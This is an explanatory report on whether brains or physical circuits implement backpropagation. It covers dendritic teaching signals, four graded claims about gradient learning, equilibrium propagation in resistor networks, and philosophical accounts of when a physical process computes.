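The idea of dendritic teaching signals dates at least to a 2001 model by Konrad Kording and Peter König. The circuits of Max and colleagues and of Galloni and colleagues build on it, but neither predicted a signal that changes sides with the direction of the error. The two-state prediction is older and goes back to Boltzmann machines.

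None of these theories predicted one-shot plasticity in CA1. Theories of learning from delayed reward had proposed that synapses keep a trace of recent activity for seconds. A child corrected two seconds after a wrong guess would need such a trace, and hippocampal synapses do keep one. But the usual versions of those theories require the sending and receiving neurons to be active together, and the recordings show that this is unnecessary.

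*Learning cortical hierarchies with temporal Hebbian updates* (2023) predicts that under target learning, neurons will respond sooner to an input after learning, and the feedback controlling them will weaken. This prediction distinguishes target learning from theories in which feedback barely changes neural activity. The paper proposes testing it by imaging excitatory and inhibitory neurons together while repeated whisker stimulation changes the synapses.

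## What it would mean to implement backpropagation

Researchers could disagree about whether a brain implements backpropagation even if they had perfect recordings of it, because they use the phrase to make claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is true of any animal that gets better at a task, while the strongest requires particular signals to travel along particular routes.

### Four claims

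From weakest to strongest, the claims are:

- *Improvement*: the loss falls.
- *Descent*: each change in the parameters points at least partly down the gradient, less than 90° from steepest descent.
- *Individual errors*: every neuron, or other part, receives a signal proportional to its own error, the rate at which the loss rises with that part's activity.
- *Reverse pass*: those signals come from a backward sweep that starts at the output and applies the chain rule.

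A small step lowers the loss if and only if its direction is within 90° of steepest descent. This rule can fail for large steps. The two-weight network followed the gradient exactly, but a step size of 0.1 still raised its loss.

Computing the correct error for each hidden neuron is a much stricter requirement than lowering the loss. Suppose two hidden neurons feed an output neuron through weights of 4 and −2, and the output error is 5. The hidden errors are then 20 and −10. If random feedback weights of 1 and 1 carry the error back instead, both neurons receive 5, which has the wrong sign for the second neuron. But the angle between (5, 5) and (20, −10) is about 72°, which is less than 90°, so a small update to the weights below using these signals still lowers the loss.

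Forward runs alone can also give a part's own error. In the original two-weight network, raising the hidden activity from 3 to 3.001 raises the loss by 0.020, so the hidden error is 0.020 / 0.001 = 20.

### Five cases

| Case | Improvement | Descent | Individual errors | Reverse pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rolling downhill in syrup | Its energy falls, but it has no separate loss | Yes, on its energy | Yes, since the force on it is the slope | No |
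| Resistor network under equilibrium propagation | Yes, for small steps | Yes, almost exactly if the push is weak | Yes, in the shift of each voltage | Disputed |
| Network with random feedback | Usually, sometimes after a rise | Usually, once the weights align | No, only rough substitutes | A backward sweep with the wrong weights |
| Evolution by selection | Usually, if the environment is stable | On average | No, each organism has a single outcome | No |
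| Digital computer running backpropagation | Yes, for small steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ball follows the gradient only because its energy serves as the loss. The same is true of a web of springs, where the force on each joint is the negative gradient of the energy with respect to that joint's position. This takes no credit assignment, because the force on a joint comes entirely from the springs attached to it, and the joint's position directly sets their lengths. A resistor far from the output does need credit assignment, because it affects the loss only through everything in between.

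In evolution, all of an animal's genes share one outcome, the animal's survival or death. A gene's own effect on survival appears only in the average over many carriers, much as each weight's slope appeared in the average over many random trials.

The only disputed entry is the one for the resistor network. Predictive coding and O'Reilly's theory of the neocortex raise the same problem, because in both, errors spread as activity settles under feedback, with no separate backward pass.

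### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for explaining any system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents quantities and what procedure it uses to get from input to output. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr used the example of a cash register, which computes a sum. It might add decimal digits column by column and carry the ones, or it might use binary numbers, and either procedure could run on gears or transistors.

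Improvement and descent belong to the computational level because they describe what learning achieves. Individual errors are representations and the reverse pass is a procedure, so both belong to the algorithmic level. The claim that a brain "implements" backpropagation is therefore mainly about that level, even though the verb suggests physical implementation. Testing each weight in turn gives the same gradient as a backward pass, so showing that a brain follows the gradient would not show which procedure it uses.

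An engineer can identify a cash register's procedure from its intermediate results, such as the carried digits. Settling is harder to analyse this way because the voltage in the divider moves between 0 and 0.5 without distinct steps, and in larger circuits neighbouring junctions adjust to each other at the same time. Whether settling has an algorithmic level at all depends on what it takes for a physical process to compute.

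### When a physical process computes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* surveys several competing accounts of what it means for a physical system to perform a computation. Hilary Putnam proposed an early one in the 1960s, now known as the simple mapping account. It holds that a system performs a computation if someone can pair its physical states with the computation's states so that one sequence mirrors the other. The encyclopedia's example is a rock warming in the morning sun. If we pair its first and third temperatures with 0, and its second and fourth with 1, then under this account the rock has computed 0101, the output of a simple switching circuit.

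The same trick would make a bead in syrup count as running backpropagation, because we can pair its positions with the numbers in the two-weight calculation. The bead's positions at six successive moments are 1, 0.37, 0.14, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.007, and the calculation produces 3, 12, 5, 15, 20 and 40.

In 1988 Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system runs every computation that has no inputs or outputs. If the inputs and outputs must match too, a system still runs every procedure that would give the right outputs. That weaker result is enough to make the dispute over what implements backpropagation meaningless, because any device that turned examples into correct gradients would be running backpropagation, weight perturbation and every other method at once.

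Counterfactual accounts avoid this by requiring the pairing to hold in circumstances that did not arise. The rock fails because at the same temperature in the evening it would cool instead of warming. The bead fails too, because nothing in it corresponds to the network's input. If the input had been 3 instead of 2, backpropagation would have produced 4.5, 18, 11, 49.5, 44 and 132, but the bead's positions would have been the same. Chalmers's *On Implementing a Computation* requires that the system's causal structure mirror the formal structure of the computation. It also requires separate physical components for the computation's separate components, which rules out pairings that treat the whole system as one component.

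On a causal account, ordinary settling still computes something. The divider computes *g₁*/(*g₁* + *g₂*) because it would settle at that value whatever its conductances were. But a warming rock computes its own temperature in much the same sense. Philosophers call the view that everything computes pancomputationalism, and Chalmers accepts a limited version, in which each system performs some computations and not others. Critics reply that "the brain computes" then explains very little. This is less of a problem for the claim that a system implements backpropagation, because that claim is specific enough to be false of most systems.

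Mechanistic accounts are stricter. Gualtiero Piccinini holds that a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to process variables by a rule that doesn't depend on what they are made of. In *Does Computation Require Representation?* (2015), he describes such a variable as one whose values can enter a system, change there and leave. The Pennsylvania circuits qualify because voltages do this, and water pressure in a network of pipes could follow the same rule. Each junction also adds up current over time as stored charge, and the encyclopedia gives integration as a typical operation of analog computers. A ball in a bowl and resistors that happen to touch in a drawer settle by the same physics but have no such function.

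The mechanistic account also allows for mistakes. The Pennsylvania circuits drifted away from good solutions because of a small bias in their update electronics. Their builders saw them as carrying out the intended learning rule badly, whereas on a causal account they perfectly carried out a slightly different rule.

The drawback of appealing to a system's function is that someone has to say what that function is. Engineers decide this for a circuit, but a synapse has no designer to decide it. Piccinini bases functions on what a system's parts can currently do, but concedes that purpose may be partly "in the eye of the beholder".

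In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir defends a different restriction, that a computing system's states must represent something. By this standard, laptops and nervous systems compute, but stomachs and hurricanes do not. Piccinini (2018), in *Physical Computation*, denies that computation requires representation. On Shagrir's view, a nudged circuit computes an error only if the shift in a voltage represents one. The learning electronics use the shift as an error, but the same shift would occur in a circuit without them.

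### The case that physics performs backpropagation

The chain of three resistors described earlier shows how close the resemblance is. Its output junction sits at 0.333 volts with a target of 0.5, and an upper junction lies between the output and the input. Suppose both junctions have a capacitance of 1 and a push of strength β moves the output toward its target. The output starts to rise at a speed of 0.167β while the upper junction is still at rest. The upper junction's speed then grows, at first at a rate equal to the output's speed times the conductance between them, just as backpropagation multiplies an error by a weight. After half a unit of time the upper junction is rising at 0.032β, and both junctions eventually slow down and stop.

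Scellier and Bengio proved that these speeds, divided by β, are the errors of recurrent backpropagation with the sign reversed. To see why a speed can count as an error, suppose someone raised the upper junction's voltage slightly in the circuit without the push. The output would not change at once, so neither would the loss. Half a unit of time later, 19% of the rise would have reached the output, and the loss would have fallen by 0.032 for each unit of rise, the same figure as in the junction's speed.

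The circuit therefore passes a causal test. Each junction corresponds to one error and each conductance to one coupling between errors. Doubling the output error would double every speed, and changing a conductance would change the errors as the algorithm requires. Chalmers worked out his account for discrete computations, though, so applying it here would require grouping the voltages into ranges. The upper junction also acts back on the output while the disturbance spreads, whereas ordinary backpropagation calculates each layer's errors only once. On a causal account, the nudged circuit therefore implements recurrent backpropagation, not the layer-by-layer version.

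Kendall similarly describes energy-minimising systems as their own backward graphs. He points out that frictionless and quantum systems share this property, so three major classes of physical system could all send errors back through themselves.

### The case that no algorithm is running

Scellier and colleagues describe their agnostic method in nearly the opposite terms, as gradient descent "without explicit gradient computations". The operator doesn't need a formula for the slope of every component, as backpropagation does, and could train a sealed system through its controls. The researchers still distinguish the method sharply from trial and error, because every update follows the gradient for the current example. In this report's terms, they claim that the method produces individual errors but deny that it uses a reverse pass.

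The circuit also obeys Ohm's law in both phases, and nothing in it switches from producing an output to learning. A disturbance from a loose wire at the output would spread in the same way, and nobody would call that backpropagation. Stern and Murugan argue that a physical system could carry out ordinary gradient descent, in which each change depends on the whole network, only by mimicking a computer algorithm with physical components. In their account of physical learning, the system's collective response to a stimulus leaves global information in the local state, where a simple rule can use it.

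Equilibrium propagation uses only the two resting states, so what the system learns does not depend on the path between them. If the parts had inertia, they would overshoot and oscillate before settling in the same state. The values along the way would no longer match those of recurrent backpropagation, but the gradient would be the same. The proof that the method works compares two ways of differentiating one energy and does not involve tracking a signal through the network.

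Both readings can appear in the same source. *Generalization of Equilibrium Propagation to Vector Field Dynamics* (2018) states that the method "does not compute explicit error derivatives", then shows that the speeds of the neurons approximate them. Quanta Magazine's *How to Make the Universe Think for Us* presents equilibrium propagation as the work of researchers who are leaving backpropagation behind, and a few paragraphs later as equivalent to it. In the same article, Scellier says that nobody in such a system multiplies two numbers: "It's done, but implicitly, just by the laws of physics directly."

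Both sides agree on every voltage, so no measurement of the circuit could decide between them. They disagree about whether backpropagation is a pattern of signals or a procedure for calculating them. The loose-wire objection is weak because stray voltages in a computer obey the same laws as its calculations. The sealed-box example shows that the operator is not applying the chain rule, but it leaves open what happens inside the box. The argument from inertia is better because it shows that only some nudged systems match recurrent backpropagation moment by moment, and that learning depends on each part receiving its own error, not on this match.

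*Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) similarly distinguishes brain circuits that "literally backpropagate error derivatives" from circuits that approximate the effect by quickly finding a rough gradient for any given connection. The model of Max and colleagues is the first kind. Its error neurons carry out the chain rule's arithmetic, so they pass a causal test. O'Reilly's theory is the second kind, because it has no dedicated error units and its feedback only roughly matches the gradient.

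### Optimising a cost and obeying a law

The word "optimise" causes a similar confusion. Marblestone and colleagues propose that brains optimise cost functions, their term for losses, and admit that many processes can be viewed as optimisation. Evolution optimises the fitness of replicators, and physicists often describe the laws of motion as minimising a quantity called the action. The action of a path is roughly the energy of motion minus the stored energy, added up over time.

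A bead of mass 1 with no forces on it, travelling a distance of 1 in one unit of time, has an action of 0.5 if its speed is steady. If it moved at speed 0.5 for the first half of the time and 1.5 for the second half, the action would be 0.625. The bead moves steadily, so it takes the path of least action, but it would do so whatever task we had in mind, and it doesn't get better at any task.

Marblestone and colleagues claim that the brain can assign credit through many layers, adjusting each neuron so that it contributes to a global outcome. They also claim that the brain can specify which costs its networks optimise, and that evolution has matched those costs to the animal's needs. The least-action principle provides neither ability, and a resistor network that only settles has neither. Such a network minimises dissipated power and cannot minimise a different quantity instead.

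Nudging gives a circuit the first ability, but the second stays with the supervisor, who chooses the targets. An animal has to produce most of its targets internally, and Marblestone and colleagues give examples of how that might work. A duckling first imprints on its parent, then uses the stored template to generate goals that help it learn other skills, such as foraging. A brain area for faces might first learn to detect anything with two dots above a line, and later train on finer signals from areas that process social rewards. If this is right, finding the brain's equivalent of the nudge would still leave unexplained how the brain produces its targets.

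### Whether brains compute at all

Some researchers doubt that "computation" is the right word for what brains do. In *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (The Transmitter, 2 December 2026), neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa (University of Maryland) and Xaq Pitkow (Carnegie Mellon University) and philosopher of science Luis Favela (Indiana University) debated whether and how brains compute cognition, and whether researchers should describe brain activity as computation at all.

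The debate followed a year of similar arguments. In an interview titled *Romain Brette reveals fundamental flaws in commonly assumed neuroscience concepts* (Middlebrooks, 2026), the theoretical neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that coding, representation and computation are insufficient to explain cognition, and that researchers should start from the processes essential to living organisms. *Why the brain is not a computer* (Cooperrider, 2026) is a discussion with the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta about whether the computer analogy has led neuroscience astray, even though it has inspired research. By contrast, *What makes computation possible in brains?* (The Transmitter, 2026) features Nima Dehghani's attempt to formalise how computation can arise in physical systems such as brains.

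Most of the question about learning doesn't depend on whether the brain is a computer. Improvement, descent and individual errors all concern quantities that an experimenter could in principle measure. Only the reverse pass is usually described as a calculation, and it too can be tested without assuming that the brain computes. If errors travel back by the chain rule, strengthening the synapse from one neuron onto another should strengthen, in the same proportion, the error signal that returns from the second neuron to the first.
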